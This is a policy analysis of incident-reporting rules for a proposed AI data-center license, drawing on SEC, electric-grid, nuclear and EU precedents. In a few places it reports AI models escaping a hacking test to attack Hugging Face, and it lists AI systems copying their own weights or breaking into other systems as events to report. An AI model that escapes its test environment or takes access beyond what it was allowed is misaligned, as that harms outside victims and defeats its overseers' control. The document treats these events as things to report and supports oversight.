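The SEC's best-known attempt to punish a company over its cybersecurity failed. In October 2023 it sued SolarWinds, whose software updates had carried the hackers' malware, and the company's security chief, Timothy Brown. The SEC accused them of misleading investors about the company's security and argued that weak cybersecurity broke the law on internal accounting controls. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, rejecting the accounting claim because those controls exist to keep financial records accurate. On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped what remained and gave up the right to bring it again. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency called this an exercise of its discretion.

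The SEC can still punish false statements. In December 2024 Flagstar, a bank, agreed to pay $3.5 million over a 2021 attack, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC, one day after learning that attackers had taken customer information, Flagstar told investors it had no evidence that the information had been accessed. But the SolarWinds ruling makes it hard for the SEC to act against a company that describes its poor security honestly. Only a body with power over security itself, such as a licensing authority, could order an operator to fix a flaw such as an unlocked server hall.

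### Public notices and a licensed facility

Public disclosure would most help people whom the operator has no other duty to tell, often including its tenants. If the operator is a public company and the breach is material, these people will at least read about it in the news, and the operator's directors will have had to discuss it, even without a government inspector.

For most other security purposes, the notice comes too late or contains too little. Responders need to know about an attack before the company has worked out how it will affect profits. Other operators need the technical details that the SEC lets the company leave out. An implant that technicians found before it did any harm would almost never be material, so there would be no notice. The notice also always names the victim, while a private warning to other operators can omit the name.

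A license would also change what counts as material. Companies must consider how likely regulators are to act, so a breach that could lead an operator to lose its license might be material even if the intruder took nothing of value. The operator would then have to announce the breach within four business days of deciding it was material, perhaps while the licensing authority was still trying to keep the investigation quiet. The authority could not grant a delay itself and would have to ask the Attorney General for one, like any other agency, so it would need the operator's report well before the SEC's deadline.

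## Which security events should a compute license make reportable?

A compute license would need its own list of reportable events, because no existing rule covers everything that can go wrong at an AI data center. The list should include some events that have not yet harmed anyone. The US electric grid provides the best evidence for this, and also shows the risk of letting operators define those events. When utilities had to report only cyberattacks that compromised or disrupted their essential work, they reported none for two years in a row. Regulators then added attempted attacks but let utilities largely decide what counted as an attempt, and utilities reported only 17 events in the new rule's first five years.

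### Ten events to consider

The table below combines threats from NIST's draft analysis of AI data centers with events listed in nuclear, European and American rules. The physical events come mainly from the nuclear rules because NIST's draft does not cover physical security. The last column is an estimate, since nobody appears to have published data on who detects these events.

| Event | Harm it may signal | Who would probably notice first |
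|---|---|---|
| Someone copies model weights | Criminals or a foreign government can run the model without its safeguards | The operator, if it sees the data leave; otherwise the tenant |
| Someone alters weights or training data | The model behaves in ways the attacker chose | The tenant, perhaps months later |
| Accelerators go missing | Someone may be smuggling chips or building an unlicensed cluster | The operator's inventory staff, or the shipper |
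| Someone tampers with firmware or management systems | An attacker may control many machines and survive a reinstallation | The operator, or the manufacturer |
| An unauthorized person gets in | Theft, sabotage or a planted device | Guards |
| An insider misuses access | Theft or sabotage that the outer defenses will not stop | A colleague, or whoever reviews the access logs |
| Someone sabotages power or cooling | An outage, damaged chips, and perhaps trouble on the local grid | The operator's engineers |
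| Someone watches the site or probes its network | Planning for an attack | Guards or network staff |
| A required security control fails | A way in that an attacker may or may not have used | The operator |
| An AI system gains access or moves data without permission | Loss of control over the model, or attacks on other companies | The tenant running it, or an outside victim |

The operator would notice most of these events first, which suits a license that binds only the operator. The main exceptions are altered weights and misbehaving AI systems. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July 2026 attack before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. An operator could report such events only if its contracts required tenants to tell it about them.

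Altered weights are especially hard to detect because accidental faults can look similar. In its summary of NIST's draft, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* lists threats that include both poisoned training data and silent data corruption, in which hardware gives wrong results without signaling an error. Another threat in the draft is that attackers could intercept traffic between data centers that train one model together. A license written for a single site should therefore also cover that site's links to others.

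### Three tests for what counts

A rule can require a report when an event has done harm, when it could have done harm, or when a required security control has failed. The choice of trigger matters most for events whose consequences are invisible or have not yet occurred.

| Event | Actual harm | Potential harm | Control failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker copies weights and nobody is hurt | Only if the rule treats the loss of secrecy as harm | Report | Report if a required control failed |
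| An employee with valid access takes home a checkpoint | Same | Report | Perhaps no report, because every control may have worked |
| Guards stop a man climbing the fence | No report | Probably report | No report, because the fence and guards worked |
| Logging fails for three weeks on the machines that store weights | No report | Depends on who judges the danger | Report |

An actual-harm test produces few reports and is fairly easy to apply once the damage is visible. However, it delays reporting until harm has occurred, as California's rule does by making weight theft reportable only if it results in injury. The proposed CIRCIA rule reduces this delay by counting a substantial loss of confidentiality as harm.

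A potential-harm test would bring reports earlier, but the operator would usually have to judge how much harm an event could have caused, and operators have reasons to conclude that the danger was small.

A control-failure test requires much less prediction, because an inspector can check whether a control such as the logging system worked. But the licensing authority must first approve a list of controls, and the test misses attacks that bypass them. A distillation attack, for instance, may use only ordinary customer accounts. A license would therefore need more than one test.

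### How the rule worked on the electric grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the reliability of the US grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the standards that utilities must follow, subject to FERC's approval. Utilities send their incident reports to an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) that NERC operates, and they exchange threat warnings through it.

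Under the old standard, a utility had to report a cyber incident only if it had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks", meaning the work that keeps the grid stable. FERC's *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (Order 848, 2018) confirms that there were no reportable incidents in 2015 or 2016. Yet the Department of Energy recorded two actual and two suspected cyberattacks on the electric system in 2016, and a federal team specializing in industrial control systems responded to 59 incidents in the energy sector that year.

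This comparison is suggestive, but the figure of 59 includes oil and gas companies, and many of the attacks may not have involved the systems that the grid standard protected. The old test also covered more than disruption. EnergySec, an industry security group, told FERC that an attacker who had gained the ability to disrupt a system had already "compromised" it, even without using that ability. If that was right, the lack of reports may partly reflect how utilities read the standard. NERC cautioned that a year without reportable incidents did not mean the risk was low.

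In July 2018 FERC ordered NERC to widen the standard. Utilities would have to report attempted as well as successful attacks on the electronic perimeter around their most important control networks, and on the systems that guard it, such as firewalls and login servers. In FERC's view, an attempt included an unauthorized access attempt "or other confirmed suspicious activity", and it said malware found inside the perimeter would count. FERC left the exact threshold to NERC.

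From January 2021, the new standard required utilities to report malware on a critical control system even if the system was still working, as FERC noted when it approved the standard in 2019. Few reports followed. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) counts two in 2021, eight in 2022, three in 2023 and three in 2024, and classes all 16 as attempts. There was one report in 2025, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider (2026), a trade publication.

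Some of the 16 were minor. In one case from 2024, a foreign computer scanned a utility's control network until the firewall blocked it. NERC's *2023 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2024) describes another that was much more serious, in which a vendor got into a utility's badge system and gave 19 of its own employees access to some of the most critical systems, although the utility had not cleared any of them. NERC still counted this as an attempt. An AI operator would surely want to treat similar access to its server halls as more than an attempt.

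### Why the wider rule produced so few reports

After the first year's two reports, NERC announced a review in its *Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2022) and sent questionnaires to about 30 companies. According to NERC's *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* (2022), most had good detection tools and trained staff, but the standard let each company define an attempt by subjective criteria, and most left some of the decision to their staff.

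Utilities seem to have used this freedom to bring back the old test. NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold Drafting Team* (2025) record a concern among NERC compliance staff that utilities were not reporting attempts because they judged the events had no effect on operations. At a meeting two weeks earlier, NERC staff and utility representatives had also struggled with how a company could establish an intruder's intent.

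A more innocent explanation is also possible: the standard covers only the most critical systems, while attackers mostly target ordinary office networks and other exposed equipment. MRO, one of the grid's regional reliability bodies, points this out in *A Collective Effort to Share Malicious Cyber Activity Benefits All*. Both explanations are probably partly true, and we can't tell from the published figures how many attempts went unreported.

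Control Global's *NERC Cyber Security Incident Reporting Is Obscuring the Truth* criticizes grid reporting more harshly, counting seven cyber-related outages in the United States that each affected at least 80,000 customers. However, the grid's definition of a cyber security incident requires "a malicious act or suspicious event" (Georgoulis 2025, *CIP-008-6 R2 Incident Response*), so a computer failure that looked accidental would not qualify, however many people lost power. A compute license must also specify whether an event has to look malicious or suspicious to be reportable. An operator may take weeks to learn whether an outage was sabotage, so it would be safer to make serious unexplained outages reportable at once.

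NERC has been trying to define an attempt more firmly since 2022. Some utilities objected, including Sunflower Electric, whose comments opposed any minimum threshold (NERC, 2022). In May 2025 Lawrence Good of the Bonneville Power Administration, a member of the drafting team, suggested covering any action that bypasses or disables a required security control, "regardless of practical impact" on the grid. This would have moved the standard toward a control-failure test, and utilities could not have justified skipping a report by saying that nothing had happened. The first ballot on a revised standard ran until September 23, 2026, according to Coyne (2026) in *Standards Update*, and the revision does not appear to have taken effect.

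Data centers may soon answer to grid regulators. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* to write standards by December 31 for the risks that large computing sites pose to the grid. The order does not itself bind any data center, as the law firm Snell & Wilmer explains in *FERC Moves to Bring Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*. It concerns the stability of the power supply, so it would not fill the gap on stolen weights. But sabotage that suddenly cut a large facility's power use could concern grid regulators as well as the licensing authority.

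### The case against reporting more

The strongest objections to Order 848 concerned the volume of trivial reports. ITC, a transmission company, told FERC that any system visible from the internet faces constant phishing emails, attempted firewall breaches and other common attacks that have almost no chance of success. EnergySec added that most failed logins are harmless. If an authority received reports of all these events, its staff might miss an important one.

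Companies also worried about the burden of reporting. Idaho Power argued that the people who write reports are often the people who would otherwise be defending the system. Two trade associations, the Edison Electric Institute and the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, feared that companies would shift their attention from voluntary sharing to compliance. FERC was not persuaded, because the commenters had not explained why a mandatory rule would displace voluntary programs.

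A wide rule with heavy penalties could also encourage defensive filing, in which a company reports trivial events to avoid later accusations of hiding something. Something like this may have happened under the SEC's disclosure rule, where many companies filed before they had decided whether an attack was material. Grid utilities, by contrast, filed fewer reports than feared, but this doesn't prove that the objection was wrong, since they kept the number down partly by choosing what to leave out.

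An authority can reduce all of these problems by not requiring individual reports for most events. The operator would instead record minor events in an internal log that inspectors could read. FERC noted that reporting some failed logins would add little work because utilities already had to log them. That reasoning applies only where a logging rule already exists, so a compute license would have to include one.

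For events that matter mainly in large numbers, the operator could send a regular summary. Utilities already give NERC quarterly data on misoperations of the equipment that protects the grid. NERC wanted to collect data on cyber incidents through the same kind of standing request, which it could change more easily than a standard. FERC refused, mainly because it wanted the power to approve the requirements and enforce them. A licensing authority could make the summary an enforceable license condition and still revise the form when attacks changed.

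Operators could also retract false alarms, as nuclear licensees can, though their staff would already have spent hours on the initial notification. A retraction would have to leave a record, or an operator could use it to hide an embarrassing event.

### An illustrative scheme with four tiers

The illustrative scheme below sorts the events by urgency. No government has proposed it. "Precedent" means an existing rule makes a similar event reportable or recordable, though not necessarily with the same urgency. "Judgment" means the placement rests only on the reasoning in this section.

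| Tier | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Call immediately | Attackers strike the site | Precedent: nuclear rules |
| Call immediately | Someone sabotages power or cooling | Judgment, by analogy with tampering at a reactor |
| Call immediately | Someone has probably copied weights | Precedent for reporting it: European code. Judgment on the urgency |
| Call immediately | Someone has probably altered weights | Judgment |
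| Call immediately | An intruder controls the management systems | Judgment, by analogy with the nuclear cyber rule |
| Call immediately | An AI system sends out its own weights or breaks into other systems | Precedent for the weights: European code. Judgment on the rest |
| Report promptly | An unauthorized person enters the server hall | Precedent: nuclear and European rules |
| Report promptly | Staff find tampered firmware before it does harm | Precedent: nuclear cyber rule |
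| Report promptly | The operator suspects an attack by an insider | Precedent: nuclear cyber rule |
| Report promptly | A credible attempt to steal weights fails | Judgment, supported by Representative Moran's bill |
| Report promptly | Accelerators go missing | Judgment |
| Report promptly | A control fails and the operator does not cover the gap in time | Precedent: nuclear rules |
| Report promptly | Someone watches the site or presses staff for security details | Precedent: nuclear rules |
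| Send in a regular summary | Outer defenses stop attacks aimed specifically at the facility | Judgment |
| Send in a regular summary | Customers appear to be attempting distillation | Judgment |
| Log only | A control fails and the operator covers the gap in time | Precedent: nuclear rules |
| Log only | Failed logins | Precedent: grid standards |
| Log only | Routine scans and blocked phishing emails | Judgment |

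Several of these placements are debatable. One missing accelerator in a facility with 100,000 may be a clerical error, while a missing truckload could supply a small unlicensed cluster. The authority might set a minimum number of missing accelerators for reporting, or let the operator finish a quick recount first. Distillation could belong in a higher tier if the model was dangerous and the imitation was likely to be good. It is in the summary because operators and tenants will often struggle to tell an imitator from a heavy user.

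An event would move up a tier when new facts made it more serious. Suppose an operator logs four brief failures of the same door lock in a month, and a guard covers the door in time on each occasion. If camera footage then shows the same contractor beside the door before every failure, the operator would have to report a suspected insider.

A license should require a report whenever an AI model gets out of its test environment, whatever the test was meant to provoke. The models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. Representative Moran's bill in the U.S. Congress excludes some deceptive or evasive behavior that a developer provokes in an evaluation, and it covers a model's attempts to move weights only "outside of a testing environment." Some exclusion is sensible, because developers deliberately tempt models to misbehave and would otherwise have to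 report successful tests.

### When theft is suspected but not proven

An operator may never be able to prove that someone copied a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up about two terabytes. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy it in under half an hour, which might set off an alarm. Spreading the copying over 90 days would mean moving only about 22 gigabytes a day, which could easily pass unnoticed in a busy facility's traffic.

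Requiring operators to report every suspicious transfer would not work either. If monitoring software flags 100 suspicious transfers a month and one in a thousand is a real theft, an operator would file 1,200 reports a year to disclose about one theft.

A better trigger would combine two facts that an inspector could check later. The operator would have to report if someone without permission had been able to read the weights and the operator could not account for the data that left the facility while that person had access. It would have a short, fixed time to look for an innocent explanation. If the logs were missing or altered, it would have to assume a theft and report it. Otherwise, a facility with poor records would have to report fewer thefts than a careful one.

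The license should also cover partial copies, because a thief who takes part of the file may already have the rest or may come back for it. Moran's bill defines weights as values "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use of the model", so an operator might argue that a thief who took a third of the file had not taken the weights. The European code avoids this argument by counting any unauthorized access to weights in secure storage.

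### When a defense holds

Existing proposals differ on whether a near miss should count when the victim's own defenses stopped it. The near-miss clause in Moran's bill excludes these cases. A draft definition in NERC's *Meeting Notes* (2024) would have included them, because it covered events that pointed to a potential impact "absent mitigations", meaning if the defenses had not been in place.

The bill's clause could fail to cover an intrusion that only the last defense stopped. The NERC draft could make almost anything reportable, because even a clumsy phishing email might lead to disaster if there were no defenses.

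One way to decide whether an event is reportable is to count the defenses the attacker still had to get past. Suppose a thief steals an engineer's password, gets into the facility's internal network and reaches the server that stores the weights, where only the lack of a hardware key stops him. The operator should report this because only one defense was left. If the network had rejected the stolen password, the operator would only need to log the attempt. The authority would have to agree with each operator in advance on which defenses protect the weights and which of them are independent, because two defenses that open with the same password should count as one.

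### When nobody has used the flaw yet

A newly discovered weakness can be as urgent as an attack, especially if other facilities use the same equipment. The nuclear rules require some weaknesses to be reported even if no one has exploited them, but there is less precedent for this in cybersecurity, and CIRCIA does not require it.

Large computer systems always have flaws. F5's October 2025 security update listed 44, and an AI data center uses products from many such suppliers. If operators had to report every unpatched flaw, their reports to the authority would mostly repeat what the suppliers had already published.

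A license could require operators to report only flaws that would let an attacker reach model weights, cross from one tenant's machines to another's, or take over the management systems. An operator would have to report such a flaw only if it was not already public, or if the operator could not fix or block it within the time its security plan allowed. An operator that found an unknown flaw in its accelerators' firmware would have to report it the same day, even if it had already protected its own machines, because other operators might still be exposed. If it found a published flaw in an ordinary office printer, it could install the update without filing a report.

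An operator should also check whether someone has already exploited the flaw. If the logs go back only 30 days and the flaw is two years old, a search that finds nothing proves little, so the report should state the period the operator could check.

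## How fast should a report arrive, and who should receive it?

A license should probably require the operator to telephone one government duty officer within an hour of reasonably believing that model weights have been stolen, tell the affected tenant at the same time, and send a written report within 48 hours. No existing rule combines these requirements, and the time limits are a judgment. They also matter less than they seem to, because they start only when someone at the operator notices the breach and recognizes what it is, which can take weeks.

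### Deadlines in existing and proposed rules

The table compares the main rules. CIRCIA's reporting rule and Representative Moran's bill are not in force, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Trigger | First report | Recipient | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites, physical events | Guards' response (attacks); discovery (most others) | 15 minutes, 1, 4 or 8 hours | NRC | 60 days after the call, for most events |
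| Nuclear plants, cyberattacks | Discovery | 1, 4 or 8 hours | NRC | 60 days after the call, for most events |
| Electric grid | The utility's own determination | 1 hour; end of the next day for attempts | Grid ISAC and CISA | 7 days after new facts |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | CISA | 24 hours after new facts |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Finding of materiality | 4 business days | The public | 4 business days after new facts |
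| Defense contracts | Discovery | 72 hours | Defense Department | No fixed deadline |
| California, developers | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No fixed deadline |
| New York, developers | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | The state office that runs the law | No fixed deadline |
| Moran's bill, developers | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days | Commerce Department | No fixed deadline |
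| EU code, weight theft | Awareness that the model was involved | 5 days | AI Office | Every 4 weeks; final report 60 days after resolution |
| EU data-center operators | Awareness | 24 hours, then 72 hours | National authority or response team | 1 month after the 72-hour report |

### What starts the clock

A rule with a shorter deadline can produce a later report if the clock starts later, as CISA noted when it proposed the CIRCIA rule. A company with 24 hours to report after confirming an incident may report much later than one with 72 hours after reasonably believing that one occurred, because confirmation can take days or weeks. The grid standard has this weakness because its one-hour deadline starts only when the utility decides that an incident is reportable.

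Discovery is usually the earliest possible trigger for a physical break-in, because guards who find a man inside the fence know at once that he is an intruder. But an analyst who sees an unexpected transfer might need hours more to recognize it as theft, so two honest operators could start counting from different moments. The Defense Department reduces this problem with a low threshold. Its rule covers activity that "may have" occurred, which JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, contrasts with CIRCIA's higher threshold.

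A deadline that runs from reasonable belief allows a short investigation first. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, quotes CISA's expectation that this should take "hours, not days" and that technical experts, not executives, would generally form the belief. The second point may be more important, because if only the general counsel can decide that a breach has happened, the deadline doesn't start to run until a meeting is held. CISA put these expectations in its commentary on the proposed rule, so they would be easier to enforce if a license stated them as conditions.

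A finding of materiality comes last because managers must first work out how the breach will affect investors. Waiting for this finding makes sense for a public announcement but could delay a security report by days or longer.

A license could require a report once the operator reasonably believes a theft has occurred, or after a fixed time, for example 12 hours from the first alarm, if staff have not ruled one out. The operator could retract the report later. The time limit would remove the advantage of investigating slowly. Twelve hours may be wrong for a particular facility, so the authority should test the figure with operators before setting a limit.

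### How long it takes to copy a model

If the connection ran at full speed without interruption, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second.

At the higher speed, the thief would finish before a one-hour deadline expired, even if the operator detected the theft as soon as it began. At the lower speed, the thief would have about 9% of the file after four hours and 54% after 24. A 72-hour deadline would expire more than a day after the copy was complete.

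The operator can cut the thief's connection without a government agency and should not wait for one. A fast report would seldom stop the copying. It would be more useful for finding out where the file went, whether the thief still has another way in, and who else the thief is attacking.

### One theft, hour by hour

Suppose that a private AI developer rents machines from a publicly traded operator in Virginia. No government or personal data is involved.

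- **Monday, 8 a.m.** A thief with a stolen administrator's password starts copying the developer's 2-terabyte model at 100 megabits per second.
- **Tuesday, 4 a.m.** Monitoring software flags the transfer.
- **Tuesday, 8 a.m.** The operator's specialists conclude that someone is probably stealing the tenant's files. They cut the connection, but the thief already has 54% of the model.
- **Tuesday, 2 p.m.** The operator tells the tenant, which suspects at once that the files include its model.
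- **Wednesday, 8 a.m.** The tenant confirms it.
- **The following Monday, 8 a.m.** The operator's managers decide that the breach is material to investors.

The next table shows the latest time a first report could arrive under each rule. It assumes that CIRCIA covers both companies, that Moran's bill is law and that the developer has signed the EU code. The table also includes the nuclear rule, the grid rule and the EU rule for operators, though none of these three would apply to this facility. The nuclear row also assumes that keeping the weights secret counts as a protected function.

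| Rule | Who reports | Clock starts | Latest first report | Hours after copying began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cyber rule, 1 hour | Operator | Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | 25 |
| EU operators, 24 hours | Operator | Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Wednesday, 8 a.m. | 48 |
| Grid standard, 1 hour | Operator | Wednesday, 8 a.m. | Wednesday, 9 a.m. | 49 |
| CIRCIA, 72 hours | Operator | Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Friday, 8 a.m. | 96 |
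| CIRCIA, 72 hours | Tenant | Tuesday, 2 p.m. | Friday, 2 p.m. | 102 |
| EU code, 5 days | Tenant | Tuesday, 2 p.m. | Sunday, 2 p.m. | 150 |
| Moran's bill, 7 days | Tenant | Tuesday, 2 p.m. | The next Tuesday, 2 p.m. | 198 |
| SEC, 4 business days | Operator | The next Monday | Friday of the second week | About 270 |
| California and New York | Tenant | When someone learns that the theft caused an injury | Perhaps never | No limit |

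The nuclear and grid rules both give one hour to report, but the reports would arrive a day apart because the grid utility would be allowed to wait for the tenant's confirmation.

The EU code, the SEC rule and California's law are the only rules in force that would apply to these companies. The AI Office in Brussels would therefore be entitled to a report on Sunday. American officials might first learn of the theft from the operator's public notice on Friday of the second week. If the operator were privately owned, they might not learn of it at all.

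All the tenant's deadlines depend on how soon the operator tells it about the breach. The six-hour delay in this example is short, but if the operator had waited a month, every report from the tenant would have come a month later.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

The example also assumes that the operator notices the theft within a day, which is optimistic. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the intruders it investigated in 2024 had been inside for a median of 11 days before the victim found out. More than half of the victims first heard from someone else. The median was 10 days when victims found the intruder themselves, 26 days when an outsider such as the police told them, and five days when the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom.

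A thief who wants to use a model secretly has no reason to reveal the breach, so the longer figures are probably the better guide. Patient spies can go unnoticed for much longer. In September 2025 Google described a campaign in which hackers with suspected links to China went undetected for an average of 393 days at American law firms, software companies and other technology businesses. These figures may not apply exactly to AI data centers, because Mandiant and Google mostly see victims who hire them, and a data center may watch its network more closely than a law firm does.

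The longer an intruder goes unnoticed, the less a shorter reporting deadline matters. If an intruder goes unnoticed for 11 days, shortening the deadline from 72 hours to 24 would cut the time between break-in and report from 14 days to 12. If the intruder goes unnoticed for 393 days, the same change would cut it from 396 days to 394. An authority that wanted earlier reports would gain more by requiring better monitoring, and by making operators keep access logs for well over a year so that investigators could trace old intrusions. It should also require every report to state when the intruder got in and when the operator noticed, so that it could see whether detection was improving.

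### The value and cost of an early report

The best reason to report quickly is probably to preserve evidence. A thief usually sends stolen files to a rented server, often at an ordinary hosting company, and may wipe the server within days. The FBI can ask the company to preserve the server's contents, but only if someone tells the FBI in time. An early report may also bring help from government analysts, who may recognize the attacker's tools and know where else to look for him.

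Early reports also let an agency notice that several companies have the same intruder. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said in a statement quoted by Mascellino that "one organization's detection is another's protection." This benefit could be large for a handful of AI facilities with similar equipment, because an attack that works on one may well work on the others.

But early information about a breach is often wrong, and the people who have it are busy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has repeatedly heard complaints about the burden of reporting. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) notes that several industry panelists said reporting to multiple agencies took time from responding to the incident. One added that collecting information for several entities at short notice can be technically burdensome. These companies would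 like fewer rules, and GAO did not measure the hours lost, but the complaint is plausible and matches Idaho Power's objection to the grid rule.

Most of that burden comes from what a report must contain and how many agencies want one. A manager could make a two-minute call without interrupting the specialists, but filling in a form on the affected systems, exploited weaknesses and attacker's methods could occupy them for much of a day. So the authority could ask for a very early report if the report needed to contain very little.

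### Reporting in stages

Reporting rules usually split the report into stages. The operator gives a few facts immediately, a fuller account after a few days, and the causes when it has finished investigating. The nuclear rules and the EU's rules for operators both work this way. A 2023 report by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) recommended that all federal agencies accept later updates.

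Updates between the first and final reports are harder to get right. CIRCIA requires them to be "prompt", which CISA interprets as within 24 hours of the event that makes one necessary, so a company would have less time for each update than for its first report. If its investigation turned up something important every few days, it could be filing updates for months. The EU code requires an update only every four weeks, which is easier to plan for but could let a developer withhold an urgent discovery for most of a month.

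A license could require both urgent and scheduled updates after the first report. The operator would call again at once if it learned something that changed what other people should do, for example that the intruder still had access or had used a previously unknown flaw in an accelerator. Everything else could wait for a scheduled update.

Applied to the four tiers of events proposed for a compute license, the deadlines might look like this:

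- For an armed attack, the operator calls within 15 minutes of the guards' response.
- For other events that need an immediate call, such as a probable weight theft, it calls within an hour of reasonable belief. It then sends a written report within 48 hours of the same moment, an update every two weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the call or, if the investigation is still going on, when it ends.
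- For events that need a prompt report, such as tampered firmware that has done no harm, it files a short written report within 24 hours.
- It sends its summary of lesser attacks every quarter.
- It logs minor events within 24 hours.

The 15-minute call, the 60-day report and the logging deadline come from nuclear rules, and the quarterly summary resembles the equipment data that utilities send to NERC. The other requirements are based on judgment. Calling within an hour is demanding, but nuclear operators already do it, and a company with a facility worth billions of dollars can afford to have someone on duty overnight.

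### What each recipient can do

No single agency can do everything that a serious breach requires.

| Recipient | What it can do | When it should hear |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing authority | Send inspectors, order repairs, change the license | Within an hour, for serious events |
| FBI | Obtain warrants, preserve evidence on other companies' servers, work with foreign police | Within an hour, for a theft or an attack in progress |
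| CISA | Analyze malware, connect the attack with others, warn possible targets | The same day |
| Commerce Department | Investigate smuggling and work with customs officers to stop a shipment | Within hours of a recount that confirms missing accelerators |
| State regulators | Enforce state AI laws; help in a local emergency | By the deadlines in state law |
| Affected tenants | Identify the stolen files, replace passwords, check their models for tampering | At the same time as the licensing authority |

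Sending every report to CISA and letting it inform the others could add up to a day's delay, though it might seem the simplest approach. U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), the codified text of CIRCIA, requires CISA to pass each report to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours and lets the President decide which agencies those are. In the example, the operator could file with CISA as late as Friday morning, and the FBI might not get the report until Saturday morning, five days after the copying began, which would give the thief plenty of time to wipe his server.

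The licensing authority could not rely on CISA's copy either. According to Fein and colleagues, CIRCIA bars regulators from taking enforcement action based on what a report contains. The law makes an exception for a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its reporting rule by filing with CISA. Unless the authority used that exception, it might read about a broken lock in a CIRCIA report and be unable to act on it.

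Operators should report thefts and attacks directly to the FBI. A publicly traded operator has an added reason to contact the FBI early, because it needs the FBI's help to delay its notice to investors.

The Commerce Department has a narrower role. It enforces export controls, so it needs to know when accelerators disappear, because a smuggler could get them onto an aircraft within a day or two. It can help much less when someone copies files from a machine that stays in the building. Moran's bill would nevertheless send developers' reports of model weight theft to Commerce, which would then need a fast way to pass them to the FBI and CISA.

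State regulators can enforce their own laws, but they can do little about a foreign hacker. Sending them full technical details would mostly create more copies for someone to steal. But if sabotage threatened the local power supply, the state's emergency services should hear about it at once.

### When the operator and the tenant each know half

In the example, the operator knew on Tuesday morning how much data had left, from which machines and through whose account, but not what the files were. The tenant could identify the files and say whether they were encrypted. If they were, and the thief did not have the key, the copy would be nearly useless and the breach much less serious.

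The operator and the tenant should each report what they know without waiting for the other. The operator should file first, because it holds the license and would usually notice the breach first. If it knows only that unidentified tenant data was lost, it should report that. The authority would then give the incident a number, which the tenant would use when it filed its own report.

The tenant should be able to send its half of the report directly to the authority. A tenant may not want the operator to know which machines hold an unreleased model or what the model can do, especially if the operator also develops models. The operator's contracts would have to require tenants to respond within a fixed time, perhaps 12 hours.

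CIRCIA allows a company to have a third party, such as a service provider, file its report, so an operator could submit one report for itself and its tenant. A small tenant without a security team might welcome this. It would work badly if the two disagreed about whose mistake let the thief in, because the authority would be relying on the operator's account.

The rule that operators tell tenants immediately should have exceptions. The tenant may be the suspect, for example if it rented machines to spy on its neighbors. The FBI may also want a few days to watch an intruder who works for the tenant. The authority could approve a delay in such cases, but should set an end date, because an innocent tenant would remain exposed in the meantime. If an intruder has taken over the management systems, the operator may not know which tenants he reached. It should tell every tenant he could have reached,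 without naming the others.

### Many reports about one attack

A new license would add one more report to a system that already requires many. In 2023 DHS counted 52 existing or proposed federal requirements to report cyber incidents, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Of these, 45 were in effect, at 22 agencies, and the deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days. In 2026 GAO counted 48 regulations from 27 agencies that required incident reports, out of 117 federal cybersecurity regulations. The two counts used different methods, so they don't show how fast the number is growing, but they do show that it hasn't fallen much.

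No company faces all 48. GAO assigned seven of them to the information technology sector, and several of those apply only to government contractors. Patrick Miller, a consultant to electric utilities, notes in Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* that only two of the 19 regulations GAO assigned to the energy sector require incident reports. He therefore thinks most of an energy company's overlapping duties come from rules for other sectors or for everyone. An AI operator would probably be in the same position, with a license, CIRCIA, the SEC's rule and its government contracts all applying to one attack.

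GAO also held a three-hour panel in July 2026 with six representatives of the energy, financial and healthcare industries. According to *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026), they described rules that made their jobs much more difficult. For example, a few of the financial participants said they might have to report one incident to the credit-union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours, and to investors within four business days, each time under a different definition. Ampyx Cyber advises caution about the panel's findings on energy, because most came from only one or two people. Nobody on the panel represented data centers or AI developers.

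### How a license could avoid adding a duplicate

CIRCIA has an exception for companies that already send a similar report to another federal agency. CISA proposed five conditions for it:

- the other report contains substantially similar information,
- it is due early enough for CISA to receive it by CIRCIA's own deadline,
- CISA and the other agency have signed an agreement to share reports,
- they have a working system for doing so,
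- a law, regulation or contract required the company to make the report.

These conditions are strict, and Fein and colleagues note that CISA's proposal identified no existing requirement that met them. The SEC's rule could hardly meet them, since its reporting period may start a week after CIRCIA's.

A new license could meet the conditions if its drafters planned for them, though timing is the difficult part. CISA would have to receive the report within 72 hours of when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and the law gives other agencies up to 24 hours to forward the reports they receive. If the license allowed the operator 72 hours, the authority would have to forward a report filed at the deadline instantly. A 48-hour deadline would give the authority the full 24 hours, which is the main reason for choosing it. The exception would not help an operator with a state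 license, because it covers only reports to federal agencies.

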